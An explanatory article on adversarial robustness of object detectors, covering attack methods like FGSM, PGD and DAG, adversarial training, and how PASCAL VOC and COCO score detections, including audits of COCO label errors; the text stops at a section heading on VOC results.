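# Adversarial robustness of object detectors: early research and the PASCAL VOC and COCO benchmarks

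## How object detectors work and how they are attacked

An object detector is a computer-vision model that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it. Each entry has a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a class label such as "dog" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Detectors developed from image classifiers, which are simpler models that give one label to the whole image. Autonomous vehicles use detectors to find traffic signs, and surveillance systems use them to find intruders.

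Small, deliberate changes to an image's pixels can make a detector fail almost completely while a person sees no difference. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) shows an example in which every colour value changed by less than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the detections were entirely wrong. Researchers have since measured this weakness, mostly on PASCAL VOC and Microsoft COCO, two public collections of photographs with labelled boxes, and have tried to reduce it by training detectors on attacked images.

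### From pixels to boxes

A one-stage detector predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. Liu, Anguelov and colleagues (2015) introduced one called SSD. It takes an image of 300 × 300 pixels in three colour channels, or 270,000 numbers, and feeds it to a backbone, the part of the network that extracts features. The backbone is VGG-16, a network already trained to classify images, with its final classification layers removed. It outputs a feature map, a coarse grid in which each cell holds a set of numbers describing the patch of image underneath. Further layers shrink the grid in steps, down to a single cell. The detector uses the finer grids for small objects and the coarser ones for large objects. In the paper's example photograph of a cat and a dog, the dog fits a box on a 4 × 4 grid but none on an 8 × 8 grid.

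Each grid cell has four or six default boxes of fixed shape, for a total of 8,732 across all the grids. For each box, small convolutional filters compute a score for every class, a score for "background", and four numbers that shift and stretch the box to fit the object. PASCAL VOC has 20 classes, so the filters compute 25 numbers per box, or about 218,000 per image.

Nearly all of these boxes cover background or duplicate one another. SSD drops those that score below 0.01 and passes the rest to non-maximum suppression (NMS). NMS keeps the highest-scoring box of a class, deletes every other box of that class that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the highest-scoring box left. SSD measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and deletes boxes whose IoU with the kept box is above 0.45. If three closely overlapping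 boxes on the dog score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, NMS keeps only the first. SSD returns at most 200 boxes.

A two-stage detector first proposes regions that may hold an object, then classifies them. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) takes a photograph, typically 1000 × 600 pixels, and uses a backbone to turn it into a feature map of roughly 60 × 40 cells. A small region proposal network slides over this map. At each position, it adjusts the coordinates of nine reference boxes (anchors) and gives each an objectness score, the probability that it holds an object of any class. NMS at an IoU of 0.7 cuts the resulting 20,000 or so candidates to about 2,000, and the 300 with the highest scores go to the second stage. This stage pools the features under each proposal from the same feature map, assigns a class and refines the box. A final round of NMS then removes duplicates. The second stage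 is the earlier *Fast R-CNN* (2015) detector, which relied on a separate and much slower program for its proposals.

The extra stage slows detection. Liu and colleagues measured SSD at 46 images a second and Faster R-CNN at 7, both processing one image at a time. Many newer detectors don't use predefined boxes. FCOS and the transformer-based DETR both predict object positions and sizes directly. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) classes both as one-stage.

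### The training loss, and why damage spreads

To train SSD, Liu and colleagues paired default boxes with the true boxes in the labelled data. A default box counts as a match if its IoU with a true box exceeds 0.5, and each true box also gets the default box that overlaps it best. The loss for an image is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\left(L_{\text{cls}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{loc}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of matched boxes and the weight $\alpha$ is 1. The classification loss $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector gives to the right class, summed over the matched boxes and over a selection of unmatched ones, for which the right answer is "background". The localisation loss $L_{\text{loc}}$ compares the predicted centre, width and height with the true ones. For a difference $z$ it charges $0.5z^2$ when $|z|<1$ and $|z|-0.5$ otherwise, so that a few badly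 placed boxes do not swamp the sum. Faster R-CNN's proposal stage has a loss of the same form. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, write a third term for objectness, which matters in detectors such as YOLOv3 that score the presence of an object separately from its class.

Training changes the network's parameters to lower this loss, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image's pixels to raise it. The class and box predictions both depend on the backbone's features, so a perturbation designed to raise only the box loss also distorts features used to predict classes.

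Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, measured how attacking one task affects the other. They attacked a standard detector with one gradient step on either the classification loss or the localisation loss, then measured class accuracy and average IoU separately. Each attack lowered both. They took the measurements before NMS, so the shared network must be responsible. When the detector is in use, NMS also links the two tasks because it considers class scores and box positions together. It can delete a well-placed box whose score has been lowered, or keep a duplicate that has been displaced. Zhang and Wang also found that the gradients of the two losses with respect to the image differ in size and often in sign, which is why later papers test the two attacks separately. The attack on the classification loss is usually called A_cls, and the one on the localisation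 loss A_loc.

### How an attacker computes the perturbation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model err. The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Detector studies often set it to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Zhang and Wang chose that value because it allows a strong attack while keeping the image reasonably similar to the original, though they describe the changes as noticeable.

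Early attacks on classifiers solved a costly optimisation problem for every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with one step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ the correct answer and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value raises the loss, and FGSM changes every value in that direction by the maximum allowed amount, $\epsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed its success to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the perturbation shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of inputs, so tiny changes to the many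 pixel values in an image can add up to a large change in the output.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test for classifiers:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\!\left(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

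In this formula $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ clips each pixel back into the permitted range. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 and the budget is 8, so it must stay between 92 and 108. The attacker starts from a random point in that range, say 103. If the gradient at this pixel is positive, a step of 8 takes it to 111, and the projection clips it to 108. If the gradient is negative, the step takes it to 95, which needs no clipping. Zhang and Wang used steps of this kind, with a random start and the full budget, to train their detectors. Mądry and colleagues preferred seven steps of size 2. The same pixel would then go to 105, 107 and 108 if the gradient stayed positive, and would reverse direction whenever the gradient changed sign.

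Chow and colleagues attack detectors using the PGD formula, which is also used against image classifiers, but change the loss. Their claim that attack techniques for image classifiers do not apply to detectors is therefore too strong.

### Adversarial training and its price

If attackers can find damaging images, developers can train on them. Mądry and colleagues stated this as a minimax problem:

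$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation searches for the worst perturbation $\delta$ within the budget, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss under these perturbations. For a detector, $y$ is the set of true boxes and labels and $L$ is the detection loss. In practice, the developer computes perturbations for each batch of training images against the current model, then updates the parameters on the perturbed images. New perturbations are needed after each update because the old ones were computed for the previous parameters.

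Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary training update. With the seven-step recipe, every update therefore takes eight pairs of passes instead of one, or roughly eight times the computation. Training with a single FGSM step takes only two pairs. Goodfellow and colleagues had some success with it on handwritten digits, where the error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images with a large budget learned to handle those images and had no resistance to PGD. FGSM training worked better at small budgets, because there one step finds nearly the same images as many steps.

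Training against PGD has drawbacks besides the extra time it takes. Small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way sometimes learned nothing and gave every image the same label. Accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) also fell. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their robust network scored 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for their large network with ordinary training.

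How much protection this provides depends on how well PGD solves the inner problem. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and kept reaching nearly the same loss. They conjectured, without proving it, that no other gradient-based method would do much better. An isolated perturbation with a much higher loss may still exist, so accuracy under PGD is an upper limit on accuracy under the worst possible attack.

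### What the attacker knows

Results also depend on the threat model, the assumptions about what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and parameters and can compute exact gradients. A grey-box attacker knows part of the system, such as the architecture but not the parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit images and observe the detections. An attacker who lacks full knowledge of the target can use a transfer attack, which computes the perturbation on the attacker's own model and then applies it to the target. Xie and colleagues found that this works best between networks of the same architecture. Detectors often share a backbone because developers reuse a few popular classification networks. Chow and colleagues expect an attack on the backbone's features to work on any detector with the same backbone.

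A defence should be tested with an adaptive attack, which the attacker computes against the defended model itself, taking the defence into account. If the defender blurs every image before detection, for instance, an adaptive attacker computes gradients through the blur as well. The CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues show that weaker tests can make a defence look much more robust than it is. Their robust network kept an accuracy of 86.0%, only slightly below its score on clean images, when seven-step PGD images were computed on an undefended copy. Accuracy fell to 64.2% when the images were computed on a second, independently trained robust copy, to 50.0% when they were computed on the network itself, and to 45.8% when that last attack ran for twenty steps.

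### Why detection is harder to study than classification

An attack on an image classifier has one target, the image's label. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, describes detection as image classification repeated for every possible box. An image of $K$ pixels has on the order of $K^2$ boxes, because two opposite corners define a box and each can be at any pixel. SSD's input has 90,000 pixels and therefore billions of possible boxes, too many for an attacker to treat one by one.

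Attacking only the regions that the detector proposes reduces the number of targets, but Xie and colleagues noticed that the perturbed image can produce different proposals, which the detector may then classify correctly. They therefore raised the IoU threshold for NMS among the proposals from 0.7 to 0.9, which left about 3,000 proposals per image instead of 300. The targets were then so dense that most new proposals lay close to one the attack had already covered.

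Failure also takes more forms. A classifier's answer is right or wrong, whereas an attack on a detector can erase an object, relabel it, move its box or invent an object that is not there. Zhang and Wang saw three of these (lost objects, changed labels and phantom objects) after a single kind of attack, with a budget of only 2 enough to change the detections completely. An attacker can also aim for one of them. In the attack family TOG, short for targeted objectness gradient, Chow and colleagues select the outcome through the loss:

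- To erase objects, the attacker names an empty list as the correct answer and steps so as to *lower* the objectness loss.
- To invent objects, the attacker keeps the empty list and steps so as to *raise* that loss.
- To relabel objects, the attacker keeps the boxes from the clean image, writes in the wrong labels and lowers the whole detection loss towards that false answer.

The names of these attacks are not fully standardized. *TOG* (2020), which introduced the family, describes another way to make a detector report nonexistent objects, which is to increase the total loss measured against the detections on the clean image. "Fabrication" attacks in two papers may therefore involve different computations. Winter and colleagues add attacks that shift boxes and attacks that slow the detector by flooding NMS with phantom boxes.

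They blame this variety, and the lack of a standard test, for slower progress in defending detectors than in defending classifiers. Counting vanished objects or checking only the labels will miss an attack that moves an object's box but leaves every object in the list. Average precision, the usual score, catches both vanished objects and moved boxes because it takes class, position and confidence into account when comparing detections with the true boxes.

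## PASCAL VOC and COCO, and how detections are scored

To measure a detector's accuracy, with or without an attack, researchers need photographs in which people have marked the objects and a rule for comparing the detector's boxes with the marked ones. PASCAL VOC and Microsoft COCO supply both. They differ in size, in how their makers produced the labels, and in how precisely their scoring rules require a box to be placed. Because the scoring rules differ, the same attack can lower a detector's score far more under one than under the other.

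### PASCAL VOC

PASCAL VOC (Visual Object Classes) grew out of a competition that a European research network held every year from 2005 to 2012. The 2007 edition matters most for robustness research, which uses its test images. In *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues (2010) describe how they made the 2007 edition.

The organisers wanted photographs taken without computer vision in mind. They downloaded 500,000 from the photo-sharing site Flickr, searching for both objects and scenes such as "living room" and "town centre", and removed near-duplicates. The annotators then worked under supervision at a single event at the University of Leeds, following written guidelines. They went through 44,269 images, discarded those that showed none of the 20 chosen classes or that they could not label with confidence, and drew a box around the visible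 part of every object in the rest. One of the organisers checked each annotation afterwards. By the time of the paper, users had reported one error, though an audit might have found more.

The finished dataset has 9,963 images and 24,640 objects. The training and validation part (trainval) has 5,011 images with 12,608 objects, and the test part has 4,952 images with 12,032 objects. The 20 classes cover vehicles, animals, household objects and people, but they are very uneven in size, with 9,218 people and only 421 dining tables. During checking, the organisers marked some objects as "difficult" because they were tiny, badly lit or recognisable only from their surroundings. The scoring rule ignores these objects whether or not a detector finds them, so an attack that hides only difficult objects does not change the score.

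*The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* (Everingham, Eslami et al., 2015) reviews the later editions of the challenge. Until 2008 the organisers collected new images every year. From 2009 they kept the previous year's images and added to them, and by 2012 the trainval set had grown to 11,540 images with 31,561 objects. The organisers had hoped to buy most of the labels on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, but the boxes its workers drew were not good enough. So the workers only indicated which classes an image contained, and trained annotators drew the boxes. Checking eventually took about half of the annotators' time.

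### The 07+12 protocol and the withheld labels

Researchers usually train VOC detectors on the 2007 and 2012 trainval images together (5,011 + 11,540 = 16,551 images, with about 44,000 objects) and test them on the 4,952 test images from 2007. Zhang and Wang adopted this "07+12" protocol from the SSD paper for their experiments on robust detectors.

The 2012 edition also has a test set, but the organisers never released its labels. Attack studies need these labels to compute the loss that a white-box attacker raises. The attack formulas of Zhang and Wang include the true classes and boxes, as do those in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (Chen, Kung and Chen, 2021). The 2021 paper trains detectors on attacks that weigh the classes in an image equally.

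An attacker without labels can instead treat the detector's output on the clean image as the correct answer, as some of the TOG attacks do, but that output may contain mistakes. The researcher would also still need the organisers' server to compute the scores, and the server limits how often anyone can submit results for earlier years. A study that compares several detectors under several attacks and budgets needs a separate scoring run for each combination.

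The labels of the 2007 test set became public after that year's competition, which gives attackers the labels they need but also lets researchers tune defences on the test set. When Everingham and colleagues released the test labels during the 2005 competition, some participants tried many settings on the test set and reported only the best result. Robust accuracy on VOC 2007 is likely to be somewhat optimistic for the same reason, unless the researcher chose the settings on other images.

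### Microsoft COCO

Lin, Maire and colleagues (*Microsoft COCO*, 2014) wanted images of everyday scenes in which objects are small, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter. A search for "dog" tends to return large, centred dogs, so they searched Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car" and for objects in particular settings. They collected 328,000 images. The labelled images contain an average of 7.7 objects from 3.5 categories, while VOC images average fewer than three objects from fewer than two categories. Only 10% of COCO images contain a single category, compared with more than 60% in VOC.

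Crowd workers on Mechanical Turk, whose boxes the VOC organisers had found too poor to use, made all of COCO's labels in three stages:

1. Eight workers looked at each image and marked which categories it contained. A category counted as present if any one of them had marked it.
2. Eight workers placed a cross on each object of those categories, up to ten per category.
3. One worker traced the outline of each object. Workers first had to pass a training task, and only about one in three did. Three to five others then judged each outline, and bad ones went back for retracing.

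The work took more than 70,000 hours. It produced a mask for each object, which is the set of pixels inside the traced outline. The object's bounding box is the tightest rectangle around that mask, so researchers can score either boxes or masks on COCO. When an image contained dozens of objects of one kind, such as a truckload of bananas, workers outlined the first 10 to 15 and marked the rest as one "crowd" region. The scoring rule ignores detections in that region.

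Lin and colleagues planned 91 categories and released 80. They dropped categories because the objects were too numerous (shoes), too rare (hair brushes), or hard to label consistently (street signs). All 20 VOC classes are among the original 91.

The 2014 release has 82,783 training, 40,504 validation and 40,775 test images. The test labels are not public, as with VOC 2012, so attack studies test on validation images instead. Zhang and Wang used a common split that keeps about 5,000 validation images, called minival, for testing and adds the rest to the training set, for a total of roughly 120,000 training images. A later edition, COCO 2017, splits the 123,287 labelled images differently. In *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024) count 860,001 objects in its training split and 36,781 in its validation split, called 2017 val. At the average of about seven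 objects per image, 2017 val has about 5,000 images, the same size as minival.

COCO is much harder than VOC. Lin and colleagues took a pre-deep-learning detector already trained on VOC 2012 and tested it on the 20 classes that the two datasets share. Its average score was 29.6 on VOC and 16.9 on COCO. If a paper that uses COCO reports lower accuracy than one that uses VOC, the difference may therefore be due to the dataset rather than an attack.

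### When a box counts as right

A detector's box almost never coincides exactly with the annotator's, so the scoring rule must set how close the two need to be. The rule measures closeness by the IoU of the predicted box and the annotator's box, or "ground truth". If two boxes, each 100 pixels square, coincide and one then slides 4 pixels to the side, they share 96 columns of pixels and together cover 104, so their IoU is 96/104, or 0.92. After 16 pixels, it is 84/116, or 0.72. It falls to about 0.5 only after 33 pixels, a third of the box's width.

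VOC requires an IoU above 0.5. Everingham and colleagues set this threshold low on purpose, because annotators cannot place every box precisely. Where to draw the box around a person with outstretched arms and legs, for example, is partly a matter of opinion.

The scoring program handles each class separately. It goes through all the boxes of that class in the whole test set, from most to least confident. A box is correct if it overlaps a true object of the class enough and no earlier box has matched that object. Every other box is wrong, so five boxes on one dog count as one correct detection and four wrong ones. An attack that pushes duplicates far enough apart to survive NMS will lower the score this way. Changing the label on a well-placed box from "dog" to "cat" causes two errors, a missed dog and a false cat.

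### Precision, recall and average precision

As the program works down the ranking, it keeps track of two numbers. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are right. Recall is the share of all true objects that the detector has found so far. Suppose a test set contains four dogs, and a detector returns five "dog" boxes that turn out to be right, right, wrong, right and wrong, in order of confidence:

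| Rank | Box | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | right | 2/2 = 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | wrong | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | right | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | wrong | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.75 |

The detector never finds the fourth dog, so recall stops at 0.75. Average precision (AP) condenses the table into one number. First, the program smooths out the dips by giving each level of recall $r$ the best precision available at that level or any higher one:

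$$p_{\text{interp}}(r) = \max_{\tilde{r} \ge r} p(\tilde{r})$$

AP is the area under the resulting staircase. The height is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, which contributes 0.5 to the area. The height is 0.75 between recalls of 0.5 and 0.75, which contributes 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The height is zero beyond a recall of 0.75, so AP is 0.5 + 0.1875 = 0.6875.

VOC 2007 used an approximation that samples the staircase at eleven levels of recall and averages the heights:

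$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{11} \sum_{r \in \{0,\, 0.1,\, \ldots,\, 1\}} p_{\text{interp}}(r)$$

In the example, the height is 1 at the six levels from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 at 0.6 and 0.7, and 0 at the last three. The sum is 7.5, so AP is 7.5/11 = 0.682.

If an attacker adds one phantom dog with a higher confidence than any of the five original boxes, those boxes all move down a place, and precision at the three correct ones becomes 1/2, 2/3 and 3/5. The staircase now has a height of 2/3 up to a recall of 0.5 and 0.6 from there to 0.75, so the area is 0.333 + 0.15 = 0.483. AP has fallen by 0.204, although the detector still finds the same three dogs in the same places. If the attacker had instead erased the third correct box, AP would have fallen slightly less, to 0.5.

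The phantom's effect on AP depends on its rank. If it had been at the bottom of the list, AP would have stayed at 0.6875, even with a thousand phantoms there, because the staircase depends only on the ranking down to the last correct box. AP depends on the order of the confidence scores but not on their values. If an attack halves every score and none drops below the detector's cut-off, AP does not change, but a product that acts only on boxes with a score above 0.5 might then detect nothing.

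The choice between the area and the eleven-point rule makes little difference in the dog example, but it can matter a lot for a detector under attack. Suppose there are 100 true objects and the detector finds only one, which it ranks first. Its AP is 0.01 by area. Under the eleven-point rule, the height at recall 0 is 1 and the other ten heights are zero, so its AP is 1/11, or about 0.09. The VOC organisers switched to the area in 2010 because the older rule was too crude to separate methods with low AP, and a strong attack pushes detectors into that range. A robust accuracy of 5 or 9 points on VOC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule the paper used.

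Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes, usually given as a percentage. AP can vary widely between classes, which the mean doesn't show. The winning entry in the 2012 VOC detection contest had an mAP of 40.9, with an AP of 61.8 for aeroplanes and 17.4 for chairs.

### From AP50 to COCO AP

The VOC score is often called AP50, after its IoU threshold of 0.5. COCO's main score, COCO AP, is the average of the same score computed at ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Like the VOC score, it is a mean over classes, although COCO papers usually write AP where VOC papers write mAP.

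The extra thresholds make the score sensitive to attacks on position. Suppose an attack pushes the box from the earlier example from 4 pixels off, with an IoU of 0.92, to 16 pixels off, with an IoU of 0.72. Under AP50 the box counts fully in both cases, but under COCO AP it passes nine of the ten thresholds before the attack and five afterwards. If a detector found every object with the right label and no false boxes, and the attack moved every box by this amount, AP50 would stay at 100 while COCO AP would fall from 90 to 50.

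Which score is better depends on the use. For counting the people in a room, a shift of 16 pixels is harmless and AP50 is more relevant. COCO AP is more relevant for a robot arm that has to grasp a cup, because the arm needs an accurate position. A paper that reports only AP50 does not show whether a defence prevents shifts that leave the IoU above 0.5. Zhang and Wang report mAP at this single threshold for both VOC and COCO, so their COCO results cannot be compared with a COCO AP from another paper.

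Neither score tells a reader which kind of failure lowered it. Additional metrics such as AP_loc and CSR try to separate the causes.

### Small, medium and large objects

COCO papers often also report separate scores for small, medium and large objects. Small objects cover less than 32 × 32 pixels, medium ones up to 96 × 96, and large ones more. Zimmermann, Szeto and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking a Benchmark*, trained a Faster R-CNN with a standard backbone on COCO and measured a COCO AP of 24.3 for small objects, 43.6 for medium and 52.0 for large, with 40.3 overall.

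Geometry explains part of the gap. A shift of 4 pixels leaves a box 100 pixels wide with an IoU of 0.92, but the same shift leaves a box 20 pixels wide with an IoU of 16/24, or 0.67, which passes only four of the ten thresholds. An attack that moves all boxes by the same number of pixels will therefore cut AP the most for small objects. The three scores are still useful for spotting a defence that protects large objects but not small ones.

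### Errors in the COCO labels

All these scores are calculated as if the human labels were correct. Two groups have relabelled COCO images and measured how much the scores change.

Zimmermann and colleagues work for Sama, an annotation company. Over several months, up to 500 of its annotators at a time went through all 123,287 training and validation images. They started from the existing labels, which they could keep, change or delete. They were told to draw outlines as tightly as possible, to split crowds into individual objects, and to ignore anything smaller than 10 × 10 pixels. The result, Sama-COCO, has more objects than COCO in 47 of the 80 classes and almost twice as many outline points. It also has flaws, as some annotators deleted the existing labels of very small objects and others left them in place. Zimmermann and colleagues regard it as neither better nor worse than the original.

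They then trained the same Faster R-CNN once on each set of labels and scored both detectors against both sets. The scores for boxes were:

| Training labels | Scoring labels | COCO AP | AP50 | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | COCO | 40.3 | 61.1 | 24.3 | 43.6 | 52.0 |
| Sama-COCO | COCO | 38.4 | 58.8 | 22.9 | 41.8 | 50.5 |
| COCO | Sama-COCO | 39.1 | 58.4 | 22.9 | 43.0 | 53.5 |
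| Sama-COCO | Sama-COCO | 40.9 | 60.8 | 25.7 | 44.8 | 54.5 |

Whichever set of labels is used for scoring, the detector trained on that set leads by about two points. A detector trained on COCO evidently learns some of its annotators' style.

Zimmermann and colleagues also scored the two sets of labels against each other, treating one as a detector's output and the other as the truth. Sama-COCO scored 48.3 against COCO, and COCO scored 47.0 against Sama-COCO. AP50, which tolerates small differences in where annotators put the edges of a box, was still only 64.1 and 62.4, so the two groups of annotators must often have disagreed about which objects to mark, or about where one object ends and the next begins.

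The best detectors of 2023 scored higher than this on COCO, which Zimmermann and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting to COCO's labels. But the comparison favors the detectors. A detector can give its doubtful boxes a low confidence, so that they come late in the ranking and lower AP only slightly. Human labels have no confidence scores to rank them by, so precision stays roughly constant down the list, and AP is roughly precision multiplied by recall. If four-fifths of the objects in each set had a match in the other, AP50 would be about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, or 64%. The annotators did disagree, but a score of 64 does not mean that they disagreed about a third of the objects.

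In the second audit, Singh and colleagues inspected thousands of masks in COCO 2017 and found several recurring errors. Outlines were coarse because workers had drawn them as polygons. The drawing tool could not cut holes, so the masks of scissors include the space inside the handles. Some masks of partly hidden objects include whatever is in front of the object, while others exclude it. Workers missed some apples and doughnuts and marked some bunches of bananas as one object. In the validation split, 410 pairs of masks overlapped almost completely, often because workers had labelled the same armchair as both a chair and a couch.

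Singh and colleagues repaired the labels partly by machine and called the result COCO-ReM, for "refined masks". They gave each old mask to the Segment Anything Model, which outlines an object given a box or a few clicks, and used its output as the new mask. They looked at every new mask in the validation split and redid about 900 by hand. To fill in missing objects, they imported labels from LVIS, a separate and more thorough set of annotations for COCO images. They also added 1,056 objects found by detectors trained on LVIS, after confirming them by eye. Finally, they removed the near-duplicates. The validation split grew from 36,781 objects to 40,689. The training split, which they processed automatically without checking it by hand, grew by 27%, from 860,001 to 1,093,027.

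All fifty published detectors tested scored higher on the COCO-ReM labels than on the COCO 2017 labels, although they had been trained on the latter. The detector that scored best on the old labels gained 7.7 points. Correcting the outlines alone raised the average score of four strong detectors from 49.6 to 57.3, and adding the missing objects then lowered it to 55.5. Nearly all of the gain came from IoU thresholds of 0.75 and above, and scores at 0.5 hardly changed. Some rankings also changed. Mask2Former, which draws sharp outlines, ranked below a version of ViTDet, which draws coarser ones, on COCO 2017 but above it on COCO-ReM. Since a model drew most of the new outlines, COCO-ReM may favour detectors whose outlines resemble that model's, though the manual inspection limits this risk.

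These scores are for masks, but most robustness studies score boxes. A box depends only on the outermost points of an outline, so rough edges and missing holes affect it much less than they affect a mask. Missing objects and duplicates affect both. The table from Zimmermann and colleagues is therefore the better guide to how much label quality changes a box score, and it suggests a change of a couple of points. That is far too little to explain an attack that makes a detector fail almost completely, but enough to cast doubt on a claim that one defence is better than another because it scores one point more on COCO.

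A different set of test images would give slightly different scores. In their retrospective on VOC, Everingham and colleagues propose a bootstrap test that redraws the test set at random many times and checks whether one method stays ahead of another. The test accounts for chance in the choice of images but not for errors in the labels.

### Clean accuracy as a reference point

Robust accuracy means little unless clean accuracy is reported with it. The Faster R-CNN trained by Zimmermann and colleagues, with a COCO box AP of 40.3 and AP50 of 61.1, is a fair reference for an ordinary detector without any defence. By 2023 the strongest detectors were well above it, and they also exceeded 48.3, the score of one set of human labels when measured against the other. For masks, Singh and colleagues found an improvement of about 70% from Mask R-CNN, from 2017, to the leading models of 2022 and 2023.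 These figures are only a lower bound on the best clean accuracy in 2026.

Detectors' rising accuracy on clean images also makes it harder to compare robustness results from different years. Zhang and Wang did much of their work on SSD, a design from 2015. If a newer detector scores higher than theirs under the same attack, it may have a better defence or just be a better detector, and readers need the clean scores of both to help judge which.

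### What the scores leave out

VOC and COCO consist of ordinary photographs and do not include attacks, so researchers choose the attack, its budget and what the attacker knows. Two papers can report mAP on the same 4,952 test images from VOC 2007 but use attacks of different strength, one with a single gradient step and the other with a hundred. The datasets also do not systematically cover bad conditions that occur without an attacker, so researchers have made versions with added noise, blur and weather effects, and a collection, COCO-O, with the same categories in unusual styles.

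Neither dataset contains video. A camera on a car records the same pedestrian in dozens of successive frames, and a detector that misses the pedestrian in one frame may recover in the next. Suppose an attack makes a detector miss the pedestrian in half of the frames. If the misses alternate with detections, software that tracks objects over time can fill the gaps, but if the misses come all in a row, the car may not brake. AP computed on separate photographs would be the same in both cases.

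The scores also do not measure harm. Everingham and colleagues based them on rankings because they had no information about how serious each kind of error would be and did not want to set arbitrary weights. Averaging all classes equally still gives some errors more weight than others. The VOC 2007 test set has 4,528 people and 206 dining tables, and each class contributes one-twentieth of mAP, so a missed dining table lowers the score about 22 times as much as a missed person. An attacker who hid every person from the detector would remove at most 5 points from the maximum mAP of 100.

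## Digital attacks on standard detectors

In a digital attack, the attacker changes the pixel values of an image file before the detector processes it. The perturbation doesn't have to keep working after being printed, photographed or viewed from a different angle, so these attacks are the easiest to carry out and measure. Xie and colleagues knew of no earlier systematic study when they tested one such attack, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), on the VOC 2007 test set in 2017. Four more attacks, RAP, UEA, DPatch and TOG, had followed by 2020. Each cut the mAP of at least one ordinary detector to about 5 or less, although the DPatch result relied on pixel values that no real image can have.

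### A wrong label for every proposal

DAG attacks two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN. The attacker keeps only the proposals that overlap a true object with an IoU above 0.1 and for which the detector gives that object's class a confidence above 0.1.

Each remaining proposal then gets a wrong label. For every image, the attacker draws a random rearrangement of the classes in which no class keeps its place, so in one image all dogs might have to become sofas and all people buses. The loss adds up over the $N$ proposals:

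$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[f_{l_n}(X,t_n) - f_{l'_n}(X,t_n)\right]$$

Here $X$ is the image, $t_n$ a proposal, $l_n$ its correct class, $l'_n$ its assigned wrong class, and $f$ the detector's score for a class before conversion to a probability. The attacker changes the pixels to lower $L$. Suppose a proposal scores 6 for its correct class, "dog", and 1 for its assigned wrong class, "sofa", which adds 5 to the sum. If the perturbation moves the scores to 3 and 4, the proposal contributes −1 and the detector classifies it as a sofa.

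At every iteration, the attacker checks which proposals the detector still classifies correctly. These form the active target set, and the next step uses only their gradients. The dog in the example has left the set, so the attack no longer tries to raise its sofa score. A proposal leaves the set when the detector gives it any wrong class, even if it isn't the one the attacker assigned.

The summed gradient $r_m$ can be very large or very small, so the attacker rescales it before adding it to the image:

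$$r'_m = \frac{\gamma}{\|r_m\|_\infty}\, r_m, \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

Each iteration divides the gradient by its largest entry and scales the result so that the pixel value with the steepest gradient changes by half a level on the 0-to-255 scale. All other values change by proportionally less, whereas FGSM and PGD change every value by the same amount, regardless of the size of its gradient. The attack stops when the active set is empty or after 150 iterations. On a Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone, it took 41 iterations on average.

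DAG does not cap the size of the perturbation, so the size depends on how long the attack runs. For the VGG-16 detector trained on VOC 2007, the perturbation was tiny. The root-mean-square change per pixel, taking the three colour channels together, was about 0.4 on the 0–255 intensity scale.

The attack also depends on having enough proposals. DAG targets about 3,000 per image instead of the usual 300, because Xie and colleagues raised the NMS threshold so that new proposals on the perturbed image would lie close to old ones. For boxes 100 pixels wide that are shifted only sideways, every candidate NMS deletes lies within 18 pixels of one it keeps at the usual threshold of 0.7, and within 5 pixels at 0.9. A new proposal 18 pixels from the nearest target covers a noticeably different part of the image, and the detector may still classify it correctly, whereas one 5 pixels away shares nearly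 all its features with a box the detector already gets wrong. When Xie and colleagues tried several thresholds, mAP under attack fell as the threshold rose, but the attack needed more iterations.

### Results on VOC and the shuffled control

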